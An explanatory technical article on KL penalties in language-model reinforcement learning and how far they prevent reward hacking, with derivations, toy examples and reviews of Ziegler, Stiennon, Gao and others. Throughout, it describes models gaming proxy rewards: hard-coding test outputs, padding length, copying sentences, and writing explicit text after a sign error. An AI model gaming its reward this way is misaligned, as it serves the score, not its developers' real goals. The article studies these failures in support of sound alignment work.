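# Do KL penalties prevent reward hacking, and what are the alternatives?

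## What is a KL penalty, and why was it expected to prevent reward hacking?

A KL penalty is a term that developers add to a language model's training objective to keep the model close to an earlier version of itself. KL stands for Kullback and Leibler, the mathematicians who introduced the underlying measure of difference between probability distributions. Developers use the penalty in reinforcement learning, where the model writes responses, a procedure scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more probable. The more probable a response has become since training began, the more the penalty lowers its score.

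Developers want a KL penalty because the score used in training is imperfect. A response's *true reward* is how well it does what the designers want, which nobody can fully observe during training. They may want an answer to be honest and useful, for example, or a program to work on inputs that nobody has tried. Training therefore optimizes a *proxy reward*, a score that stands in for the true one. *Reward hacking* is gaining proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the true reward, or that harms it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two examples from chatbots: long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, and repetition of rare tokens (words or pieces of words) that happen to raise the score. A coding model might instead write a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Reward hacking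 appears in measurements as *overoptimization*, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, often after improving for a while. Overoptimization differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of its task, whereas an overoptimized one, as Lambert points out, really has become better at the proxy, which was the wrong target.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the proxy is a *reward model*, a neural network trained on people's comparisons of responses to predict which response a person would prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer to a math problem or runs tests on code. GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, samples several responses to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Because the algorithm receives only the scores, it also reinforces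 hacks that score well.

### The objective

Call the model in training the policy, π, and the model to which training compares it the reference policy, π_ref. The reference is usually a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. For a given prompt, the KL divergence between them is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The KL divergence is the average log ratio of the trained policy's probability for a response y to the reference's probability for it, taken over responses sampled from the trained policy. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

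KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. This direction, reverse KL, becomes large when the new model puts substantial probability on outputs that the reference made very unlikely. It penalises dropped behaviour much less. If the new model stops producing outputs that held half of the reference's probability and scales up the rest in proportion, the divergence is only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

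Training then maximizes

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the proxy reward, the average runs over the policy's own responses, and β, the KL coefficient, sets how much reward must compensate for each nat of movement. A value of β means little without the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, dealt with this by normalizing their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's outputs.

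A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response is a product of token probabilities and the log-ratio is a sum:

ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)] = Σ_t [ln π(y_t | y_<t) − ln π_ref(y_t | y_<t)]

Here y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is everything before it, including the prompt. In practice, the training code samples a response, runs both models over it, takes the difference of their log-probabilities at each token, and subtracts β times that difference from the reward. The difference at a single token can be negative, which adds to the reward, but the average over the policy's responses is never negative.

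Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the reference, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and adjusted β during training, raising it when the measured KL was above the target and lowering it when the KL was below, by at most 2% per step. Their targets were 6 nats for a task of writing vivid descriptions and 10 nats for one of writing cheerful text. A KL of 10 nats means that the policy's outputs are typically some 22,000 times more likely under the policy than under the reference, or about 1.5 times more likely per token for continuations of 24 tokens.

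### The optimum, and when a hack overtakes an ordinary response

The policy that maximizes J has an exact form. Write both terms as sums over responses:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Because r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) ln [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The quantity in the denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values do not sum to one. Let Z be their sum, and define

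π⋆(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting gives

J(π) = −β KL(π ‖ π⋆) + β ln Z

The last term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two arguments are equal. The best policy is therefore π⋆, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Every response that the reference could produce keeps a nonzero probability. If one response has a higher proxy reward than another, its odds against the other are higher under π⋆ than under the reference, whatever the value of β.

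Dividing the formula for a hack by the formula for an ordinary response removes Z:

π⋆(hack) / π⋆(ordinary) = [π_ref(hack) / π_ref(ordinary)] × exp([r(hack) − r(ordinary)] / β)

The hack becomes the likelier of the two when this ratio passes one, which happens when

r(hack) − r(ordinary) > β ln [π_ref(ordinary) / π_ref(hack)]

The right-hand side measures how much the penalty protects against the hack. It grows with β, but only logarithmically with the hack's rarity. At β = 1, a hack a thousand times rarer than an ordinary response needs a reward advantage of 6.9 to become more likely than that response, and a hack a million times rarer needs 13.8.

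Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference policy gives an ordinary one with probability 0.7, a good one with probability 0.299 and a hack with probability 0.001. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 5, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. The proxy therefore matches the true reward on 99.9% of the reference policy's responses and is badly wrong on the remaining 0.1%. The optimal policies are as follows.

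| Policy | Ordinary | Good | Hack | Proxy reward | True reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70.0% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0.304 | 0.298 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 58.1% | 40.9% | 1.0% | 0.460 | 0.399 | 0.04 |
| β = 1 | 42.1% | 48.9% | 8.9% | 0.936 | 0.400 | 0.43 |
| β = 0.5 | 2.8% | 8.9% | 88.3% | 4.505 | −0.795 | 5.79 |

At β = 2, the penalty works. The good response becomes more common, the hack stays at about 1% of outputs, and true reward rises from 0.298 to about 0.40. At β = 1, true reward is almost the same, but the hack now makes up 9% of outputs and cancels the gain from the extra good responses. True reward is highest between these two settings, at about 0.43 near β = 1.25. The condition above implies that the hack becomes more common than the ordinary response once β falls below 5 / ln 700, or about 0.76. At β = 0.5, true reward has fallen to about −0.79, while the proxy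 reward has risen sharply.

A developer who knew all these numbers could pick a safe β, but in a real run nobody knows the true rewards or how high an undiscovered hack would score. The formula also describes the optimal policy, which training may not reach. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal policy for one of their tasks and found that a standard run of two million samples fell well short of it, though longer training closed most of the gap. A short run can therefore avoid a hack that dominates the optimal policy, because the hack was rarely sampled during training.

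### Where the penalty came from

Researchers used the KL penalty on other pretrained sequence models before they used it on large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to recurrent neural networks that generated melodies and molecules. They took it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward while being penalized for departing from a prior policy. Because hand-written rewards are incomplete and often untrustworthy, they wanted the reward to correct particular faults while the network kept what it had learned from data, which is close to the reason for using the penalty today. This worked in the music task, where the share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63% to almost nothing.

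In the molecule task, however, the team observed that the model could exploit the reward by writing the one-letter molecule "N" repeatedly, or long chains of carbon atoms, so they added further terms to the reward to stop it. The paper does not give the weight of the KL term at that point, so we cannot tell whether the penalty failed or was merely weak. Even the final model leaned toward simple, carbon-heavy molecules, and a standard score of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417 although the reward included it. The team attributes this partly to carbon already being highly probable under the original network. We would expect this from the formula for the optimum, because a shortcut that is already likely under the reference adds very little KL.

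The clearest early case for the penalty is *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019), which rewarded chatbots for asking questions and for signs that a person was enjoying the conversation, such as positive sentiment and laughter. Without the penalty, the model asked a question at every turn and filled each message to the 30-token limit with sentences that made little sense. With the penalty, it wrote plausible language and became more polite and cheerful. People who talked to the bots gave the penalized versions total ratings of about 14 to 14.7, against 11 to 12 for the versions trained on reward alone. But according to a footnote in the paper, reinforcement learning raised the signals of enjoyment relative to the original pretrained model without raising the ratings of quality, so the penalty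 prevented a collapse but did not make the proxy a good measure of conversation.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, using a reward model trained on human comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied it to models of up to 6.7 billion parameters that summarized Reddit posts. Both papers give the rationale that later work on RLHF adopted. A reward model learns from a limited set of outputs, most of them from the reference policy or models near it, and there is reason to trust its scores on similar text. If the policy drifts to text unlike anything in that set, the reward model has to extrapolate, and optimization will find text that it scores too highly. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that the penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward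 is valid.

The argument holds only if the proxy is sound near the reference and KL distance tracks where the proxy goes wrong. The first condition failed in Ziegler and colleagues' summarization experiments. Even with the penalty, their main models became what they called "smart copiers", lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Human labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones by 96% to 4% on the Reddit posts and 84% to 16% on the news articles. Ziegler and colleagues found this worrying and concluded that labelers had probably been checking for copying as a quick guide to accuracy, so the reward had captured something other than the quality the researchers wanted. Copying did have merit, since most of the copied summaries were accurate and most of the original model's were not. But the starting model already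 copied some of the time, and the behaviour was not far from the reference in KL. Stiennon and colleagues kept the penalty and worked on the labels, with detailed instructions, regular feedback to labelers and checks on how often labelers agreed with the researchers.

The rationale is weaker for RLVR. A test suite is not fitted to the reference policy's outputs, so there is no particular reason to expect its errors to occur far from them.

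### The Bayesian reading, and what else the penalty is for

The formula for π⋆ has the same form as Bayes' rule, which describes how to update beliefs on evidence. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence supplied by the reward, and the optimum as the posterior. On this view, training with the penalty fits the policy to that posterior, a standard technique called variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of the same equivalence for whole trajectories of an agent. A larger β gives the evidence less weight, so a strong penalty leads to a modest update (*Conditioning Predictive Models*, 2023).

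This Bayesian view explains the penalty's form and makes its limits easier to see. The reward serves as evidence, and a hack makes that evidence misleading. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the evidence but cannot detect that the evidence is false, so the only resistance to a hack is the low probability the prior assigns to it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between defining the wrong target distribution and approximating the right one badly. Reward hacking is the first kind of failure, and approximating the wrong target more closely makes it worse. Their limitations section acknowledges that reward models are proxies with errors that models trained against them can exploit.

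Korbak and colleagues defend the penalty mainly as a way to prevent what they call distribution collapse. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, or on a few that tie. A model that always gives the same answer, however good, is a poor language model. They stress that collapse would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, so preventing it is a separate goal from preventing reward hacking. In early papers, Stiennon and colleagues also describe the penalty as encouraging exploration, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on it to keep text coherent and on topic, because they had asked labelers to judge only style. When Ziegler and colleagues removed it, the model produced strings such as "easily easily easily!". Developers also monitor the divergence during training, since a very large value can point to a bug.

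These uses help explain why the penalty remains standard. Lambert describes it as the most popular form of regularization in RLHF as of 2026, although some recent RLVR recipes drop it and *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that it often changes little compared with stopping training at a chosen KL. These uses can also lead people to overestimate what the penalty does, because a model can stay fluent and varied while its true reward falls.

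A coding error in Ziegler and colleagues' work helps separate the effect of the KL penalty from that of the reward. The error flipped the sign of the reward, which alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but it also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The resulting model pursued the lowest-rated text while staying close to natural language, which Ziegler and colleagues described as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". Because labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, the model soon wrote only those, even when the prompt was innocent.

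## Does KL divergence measure a loss of quality?

KL divergence depends only on how probable each response is under two policies, not on what the response means or how good it is. In Ziegler and colleagues' work, a sign-flip error trained a model toward the lowest-rated text. The optimum of such training is π_ref exp(−r/β) / Z, while the optimum of ordinary training is π_ref exp(r/β) / Z. If the rewards of the reference policy's responses are spread symmetrically around their average, both optima have the same KL divergence from the reference, so a developer could not tell from the KL which one a run was approaching. The team had introduced the error while reorganising code and found it only after training had finished, because they were asleep during the run. They proposed a safeguard that relies on labelers rather than KL. A labeler who saw what the model was writing could stop the training,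 much as any worker in Toyota's factories can pull a cord to halt the line.

### The best of eight and the worst of eight

The same thing happens without any training. In *best-of-n sampling*, a developer draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Let u be the rank of a response among everything the reference policy might write for the prompt, running from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. Keeping the best of n multiplies the density at rank u by n uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 draws must all rank lower. The KL divergence from the reference is therefore

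∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 8, the KL divergence is 1.20 nats. The selected response outscores a fresh response from the reference policy 8 times out of 9, by a formula in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024). If the developer instead returns the *lowest*-scoring of the eight, the factor becomes n(1 − u)ⁿ⁻¹. The integral has the same value, so the KL is again 1.20 nats, but the selected response wins only 1 time in 9.

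Gui and colleagues point out that policies at the same KL level can behave in radically different ways, so it is unclear how well a limit on KL protects the qualities that developers want to leave alone. They ran into this problem when they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue and summarization and compared their own method with DPO and IPO, which learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. At the same win rate as their method, DPO and IPO sometimes nearly doubled the average response length. Any reader would notice that change, but the estimated KL did not reflect it well.

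Gui and colleagues partly blame the difficulty of estimating KL over long texts from a limited sample. But an exact measurement might not have helped much. Suppose a model is equally likely to end its response at every token, and training halves that chance and changes nothing else. Responses become twice as long on average, but the KL divergence is only about 1 − ln 2, or 0.31 nats. Real training changes other things too, but the extra length alone adds very little to the KL divergence.

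### Cheap harm and expensive style

A KL penalty can penalize a harmless writing habit slightly more than a dangerous response. If a policy always gives the same response to a prompt, and the reference policy would have given it once in a thousand times, the KL divergence on that prompt is ln 1000, or 6.91 nats, whether the response is a mild joke or instructions for poisoning someone. If another policy differs from the reference only in always writing "do not" where the reference chose evenly between "do not" and "don't", each such choice adds ln 2 nats, so a response with ten of them has a divergence of 6.93 nats.

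Averaging over prompts can also hide harm. If the policy gives its one-in-a-thousand response on only 1% of prompts and matches the reference on the rest, the average KL falls to 0.07 nats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that some changes to a policy add KL without affecting reward, while very small, targeted changes could alter its behaviour substantially at low KL. In a glucose-control task, for instance, small changes in action probabilities are enough to lead to bad states, and researchers who train against pessimistic rewards have found good policies at high KL.

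### KL values from different methods

Two methods can reach the same KL without having optimized equally hard. Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, which is a KL of about 10 nats by the best-of-n formula. A policy trained by reinforcement learning to 10 nats has not necessarily undergone the same selection.

The formula is only an upper bound in general. It assumes that no two draws tie, as if scores were continuous, but a language model's responses are discrete. Gui and colleagues, citing Beirami and colleagues, note that the true divergence is smaller, though very close to the formula's value when every individual response is improbable. For short answers the gap can be large. If the reference policy answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, selection cannot raise the divergence above ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 for n = 1,000.

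The larger problem is that reinforcement learning and best-of-n use KL differently. Gao and colleagues optimized the same reward models with both methods and scored the results with a *gold reward model*, a larger model standing in for the true reward. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. They explain that best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n, whereas reinforcement learning builds each update on the one before. Without a penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. They conclude that KL should not be used to compare how much different algorithms have optimized.

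A theoretical result from Gui and colleagues helps explain the difference. They show that best-of-n's win rate against the reference is always less than one percentage point below the highest possible at the same KL. If a trained policy has the same win rate but much more KL, the extra KL comes from changes that do not raise its win rate. Those changes need not be harmful. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n, and the two methods looked much more alike when compared by proxy reward rather than by KL.

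### Estimating KL from samples

Nobody can sum over every possible response, so developers estimate KL from the responses that the policy produces. The simplest estimator, usually called k1, is the log-ratio introduced earlier. Its average is exactly right, but individual values vary widely and can be negative. A popular alternative, k3, adds a term whose average is zero:

k3 = ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)] + π_ref(y) / π(y) − 1

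The k3 estimator is never negative and usually varies less than k1. The k2 estimator, half the square of the log-ratio, is biased but accurate when the policies are close. In small numerical tests, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) found that k2 had lower error than k1 on small samples but higher error on large ones, where its bias dominated. Overall, k3 had the lowest error. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the noise by averaging over the possible next tokens at each step instead of using only the sampled one.

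An unbiased estimator can still be far from the true value on most samples. Suppose the policy in the earlier example, which drops half of the reference's outputs at a KL of about 0.69 nats, still produces those outputs very rarely. A sample will probably contain none of them, and on all the others π is twice π_ref, so k1 gives 0.69 but k3 gives only 0.19. The average of k3 is correct only because k3 is enormous on the outputs that almost never appear.

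### When the penalty in the code is a different penalty

More serious errors can arise when training code uses an estimate to change the model. The gradient of the KL divergence, which gives the direction in which each parameter raises it, has two parts:

∇KL = Σ_y ∇π(y) ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)] + Σ_y π(y) ∇ ln π(y)

The first part reflects changes in how often the policy produces each response. The second reflects changes in the log-ratio of a given response, and it is always zero, because π(y) ∇ ln π(y) equals ∇π(y), which sums to zero over all responses since the probabilities always sum to one. If a developer puts k1 into the loss and lets software differentiate it, the software treats the sampled responses as fixed and computes only the second part. The penalty then adds only noise that averages zero. In Tang and Munos's tests, a policy trained this way to approach its reference moved further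 from it.

Subtracting k1 from the reward, as the original RLHF recipe does, gives the correct gradient, but many GRPO implementations put k3 into the loss instead. Tang and Munos show that, for single-token responses, the k3 loss follows the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the *forward* KL, which averages over the reference policy's responses rather than the trained policy's. The error is worse for longer responses because a token-by-token loss ignores how each token affects later ones, and the resulting gradient is not that of any divergence between whole responses.

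Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on math problems with k1 and k3 in each position. The middle column below shows what each choice penalizes in the single-token case.

| Estimator and position | What it penalizes | Training in Shah and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL, as intended | Stable |
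| k1 in the loss | Nothing, on average | Unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Collapsed |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL | Stable |

The entry for k3 in the reward can be derived from the other results. Using k3 in both the reward and the loss gives the correct gradient, so the reward term's gradient must be the difference between the correct gradient and the loss term's. Used alone, k3 in the reward therefore penalizes reverse KL but *rewards* forward KL, which encourages the policy to stop doing what the reference model does. That may be why the runs with k3 only in the reward collapsed. Shah and colleagues found that models trained with the correct gradient were also more accurate on math and on college-level science questions outside the training task. They did not measure reward hacking.

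The difference could matter for hacking all the same. With a forward KL penalty, the optimal policy is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is a number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Apply this to the earlier example with three possible responses, one of them a high-scoring hack that the reference policy gives once in a thousand.

| β | Hack's share with reverse KL | Hack's share with forward KL |
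|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 57% |
| 1 | 9% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 89% |

Forward KL gives almost no protection here because it averages over the reference policy's responses, which almost never include the hack. The penalty comes entirely from making the other responses rarer. The example does not prove that GRPO's usual penalty is this weak, because a real run may not reach the optimum described and real responses have many tokens. But it does mean that two experiments with "a KL penalty" and the same β may have tested different penalties.

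### Using both directions to detect a new behaviour

The contrast between the two directions can also help with monitoring. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) studied training on two rewards at once, such as one for correct answers and one for short answers. Models often abandoned the harder goal, and some gave only a guess a few tokens long. To decide which reward to trust, the team first trained a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps. They then prioritized the reward whose copy had moved least from the original, measured by reverse KL per token.

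They chose reverse KL because it is very sensitive to what they call an invented mode, meaning responses that the original model almost never gave. Suppose a fraction ε of the new policy's outputs comes from such a mode and the rest follow the original model's distribution. The forward KL can be at most −ln(1 − ε), which is 0.051 nats for ε = 5%, however strange the new outputs are. The reverse KL has no such limit and grows as the original model's probability for those outputs shrinks.

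Li and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation on bell curves rather than language models. Moving 5% of the probability to a new peak six standard deviations away gave a forward KL of 0.05 and a reverse KL of 0.70. Shifting the whole curve, their stand-in for ordinary drift, raised both by the same amount. For shifts of up to one standard deviation, the gap between the two stayed at about 0.63 to 0.65, so it still revealed the new peak when drift accounted for most of the forward KL. When the original distribution had two peaks and the new one dropped one of them, forward KL was the larger, at 8.31 compared with 0.69 for reverse KL. They therefore describe reverse KL as a monitor for invention and forward KL as a monitor for forgetting. A policy that only becomes more or less varied can also produce a gap, so a gap does not prove that there is a new behaviour.

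With real language models, the team used only reverse KL to make the choice, and it worked in all eight comparisons. Copies trained on the secondary reward had moved 2.8 to 23 times as far per token as copies trained for correctness. Forward KL was less reliable and would have led to the wrong choice for one model, where it was 0.15 per token for the copy trained for brevity and 0.68 for the copy trained for correctness.

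These results support comparing runs from the same starting model, but not setting a fixed KL limit. One copy trained purely for correct math answers reached a reverse KL of 1.01 per token, more than the 0.82 of a smaller model trained purely to write fast programs, whether or not they worked. Dividing by length can also change which copy appears to have drifted further. In one comparison, the brevity copy's reverse KL was 3.47 per token and the correctness copy's was 0.29. Li and colleagues mention that a copy trained on a secondary reward may end up writing only nine tokens, which at 3.47 each comes to about 31 nats. The correctness copy would pass that total after 108 tokens, and such copies write hundreds. The standard penalty multiplies β by the total for the whole response, so it could be larger for the copy that solves the problems. Neither measure would detect a hack that the original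 model already performs often, like the copied sentences in Ziegler and colleagues' summaries. Li and colleagues also caution that low drift does not guarantee agreement with the true reward.

### KL and forgetting

KL divergence does track one kind of lost quality fairly well, the loss of skills that a model had before training. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. Models trained with reinforcement learning performed about as well on the new task and forgot less. In a small image-classification task, plotting forgetting against the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, gave the same curve for both methods.

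They also tested whether KL itself explained how much a model forgot or merely varied with the training method. They constructed the set of answers that would solve the new task with the smallest possible KL, and trained a model on it by supervised fine-tuning. That model kept more of its earlier skills than the one trained by reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than a correlation because the experiment changed the KL while keeping the supervised method fixed.

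The relationship between KL and forgetting looks looser in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO produced less KL and less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but the correlation across all its models, methods and datasets was 0.52, so KL accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* also notes that this is the forward KL, KL(original ‖ trained), whereas the standard penalty in RLHF limits the reverse.

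## What happens to true reward when the penalty is made stronger or weaker?

Researchers can test how a KL penalty affects true reward by training the same model several times with different values of β and measuring the quality of its responses. The experiments described here date from 2020 to 2024 and used models of up to about 7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

Stiennon and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries by training policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different β, and asking labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Under light optimization, the summaries improved. Under stronger optimization, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became anti-correlated with their preferences. One policy reached a KL of 250 nats. Since the summaries had to be shorter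 than 48 tokens, that is more than 5 nats per token, which makes a typical token over 180 times as likely under the trained policy as under the original.

### Replacing the labelers with a gold model

Human ratings are too expensive to trace this rise and fall in detail, so Gao and colleagues scored their policies with a gold reward model. This model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained language models to follow written instructions. Gao and colleagues had a policy write pairs of responses and marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept another 10,000 for validation. They then optimized a policy against each proxy.

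The gold model is deliberately larger than the proxies. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that this imitates real RLHF, where human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

Gao and colleagues print the responses that best-of-n selected with a 12-million-parameter proxy for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, it selected "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it selected a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it selected a description of a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are noisy, and only averages over many prompts follow a clean trend. The last answer also points to a weakness in the design, because the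 gold model scored the pothole higher than the sponge.

### The fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and let R be the average gold score, set to zero for that policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted their results:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d (a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b ln d)

The constants a and b are positive, and their values depend on the optimization method and the reward model. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how soon it stops rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where its slope, a − b ln d − b, is zero. It returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), where the KL is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

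The table applies the reinforcement-learning formula with a = 1 and three values of b, chosen only for illustration.

| b | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold score at the peak | KL where the gain is gone (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 41 | 2.2 | 303 |
| 0.30 | 106 | 3.1 | 786 |
| 0.25 | 403 | 5.0 | 2,981 |

Small changes in b greatly shift the KL at which true reward peaks. A limit of 100 nats would be about right for b = 0.30, far too loose for b = 0.35 and needlessly strict for b = 0.25. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, a was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. A KL limit that suits one reward model may therefore be wrong for another, and a developer without a gold model cannot determine b from the proxy scores.

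More training data for the reward model also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better gold scores than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

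Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (a KL of about 6 nats). It then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is a fairly demanding test. The evidence for the reinforcement-learning formula is weaker. They picked it after trying several alternatives, and it cannot be right near the start of training, where it implies an infinite slope.

Ordinary noise in the proxy would not make true reward fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average, Var(true) / [Var(true) + Var(noise)] points of true reward. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, half of the proxy gain is real on average, and true reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to the reward model's errors on responses unlike its training data, the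 kind of failure the KL penalty was supposed to prevent. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran almost all of their reinforcement learning with β = 0, but in one experiment they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size using several values of β. The gold score depended only on the KL that the policy had reached, whatever the value of β. Without a penalty, a run kept moving along the curve of gold score against KL, while a large enough β made it settle at some point on the same curve. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold score as *early stopping*, which here means ending an unpenalized run once it reaches a chosen KL.

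On the table's b = 0.30 curve, the gold score is about 2.5 if β makes the policy settle at 20 nats. It is 3.1 at 106 nats and falls to 2.0 at 400 nats. The penalty is useful because it can keep a run from going past the peak, but no value of β gives a score above 3.1. A developer has to know roughly where the peak is to choose β well, and that knowledge would also be enough to choose a stopping point.

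At any given KL, the penalized runs had higher proxy scores than the unpenalized ones but no higher gold scores, so the gap between the two scores widened. The formula for the optimal policy gives a reason to expect the higher proxy scores. π⋆ has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its KL, because a policy with the same KL and more proxy reward would have a higher J. The penalty therefore discourages changes that increase KL without raising the proxy reward. A developer who compared two runs at equal KL by their proxy scores would have preferred the penalized one, even though its gold score was no higher.

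Retraining the reward model on fresh labels might raise the gold score at a given d, which changing β could not do. If developers retrain it k times, at equal steps of d, the formula adds b d ln k to the final gold score. For b = 0.30 and d at the old peak, four rounds would add about 4.3 to a score of 3.1. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that a and b stay the same in every round, and they did not test it.

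### How far the early-stopping result can be trusted

Gao and colleagues tested β with one algorithm, one policy size and one reward model size, and they warn that their finding about it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (the settings of the training run). They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of itself. This also slows the policy's movement away from the original model, so the runs with β = 0 were still somewhat constrained. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they could not explain why.

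Another limitation is that the gold model had the same architecture as the proxies, so they may share errors that people would notice. The experiment also leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want. Ziegler and colleagues' labelers preferred copied summaries, and a gold model trained on such labels would have scored copying as an improvement. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and cautioned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

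Later work has confirmed the rise and fall of true reward with other models and judges, but that alone does not confirm the claim about β. Testing that claim requires comparing penalized and unpenalized runs at the same KL. More recent RLHF experiments compare the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, no regularization and, in 2026, gradient regularization, which steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward. Their results belong in the discussion of those alternatives.

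### Overoptimization in DPO and similar methods

Because DPO trains directly on preference pairs, it has no separate reward model to exploit. Its loss also has no explicit KL term, but it does contain β. Solving the formula for the optimal policy for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)] + β ln Z

DPO puts this expression into the loss that developers normally use to train a reward model. That loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so ln Z cancels, and training raises

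β ln [π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − β ln [π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)]

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. With a smaller β, the probabilities have to change more to produce the same difference, so the policy usually ends up further from the reference.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries and used GPT-4 to compare the results with human-written summaries. Win rates rose with KL at first and then fell. In the runs with the loosest constraints, they often peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, then declined while KL kept growing. A smaller test with a different model on dialogue data gave similar curves.

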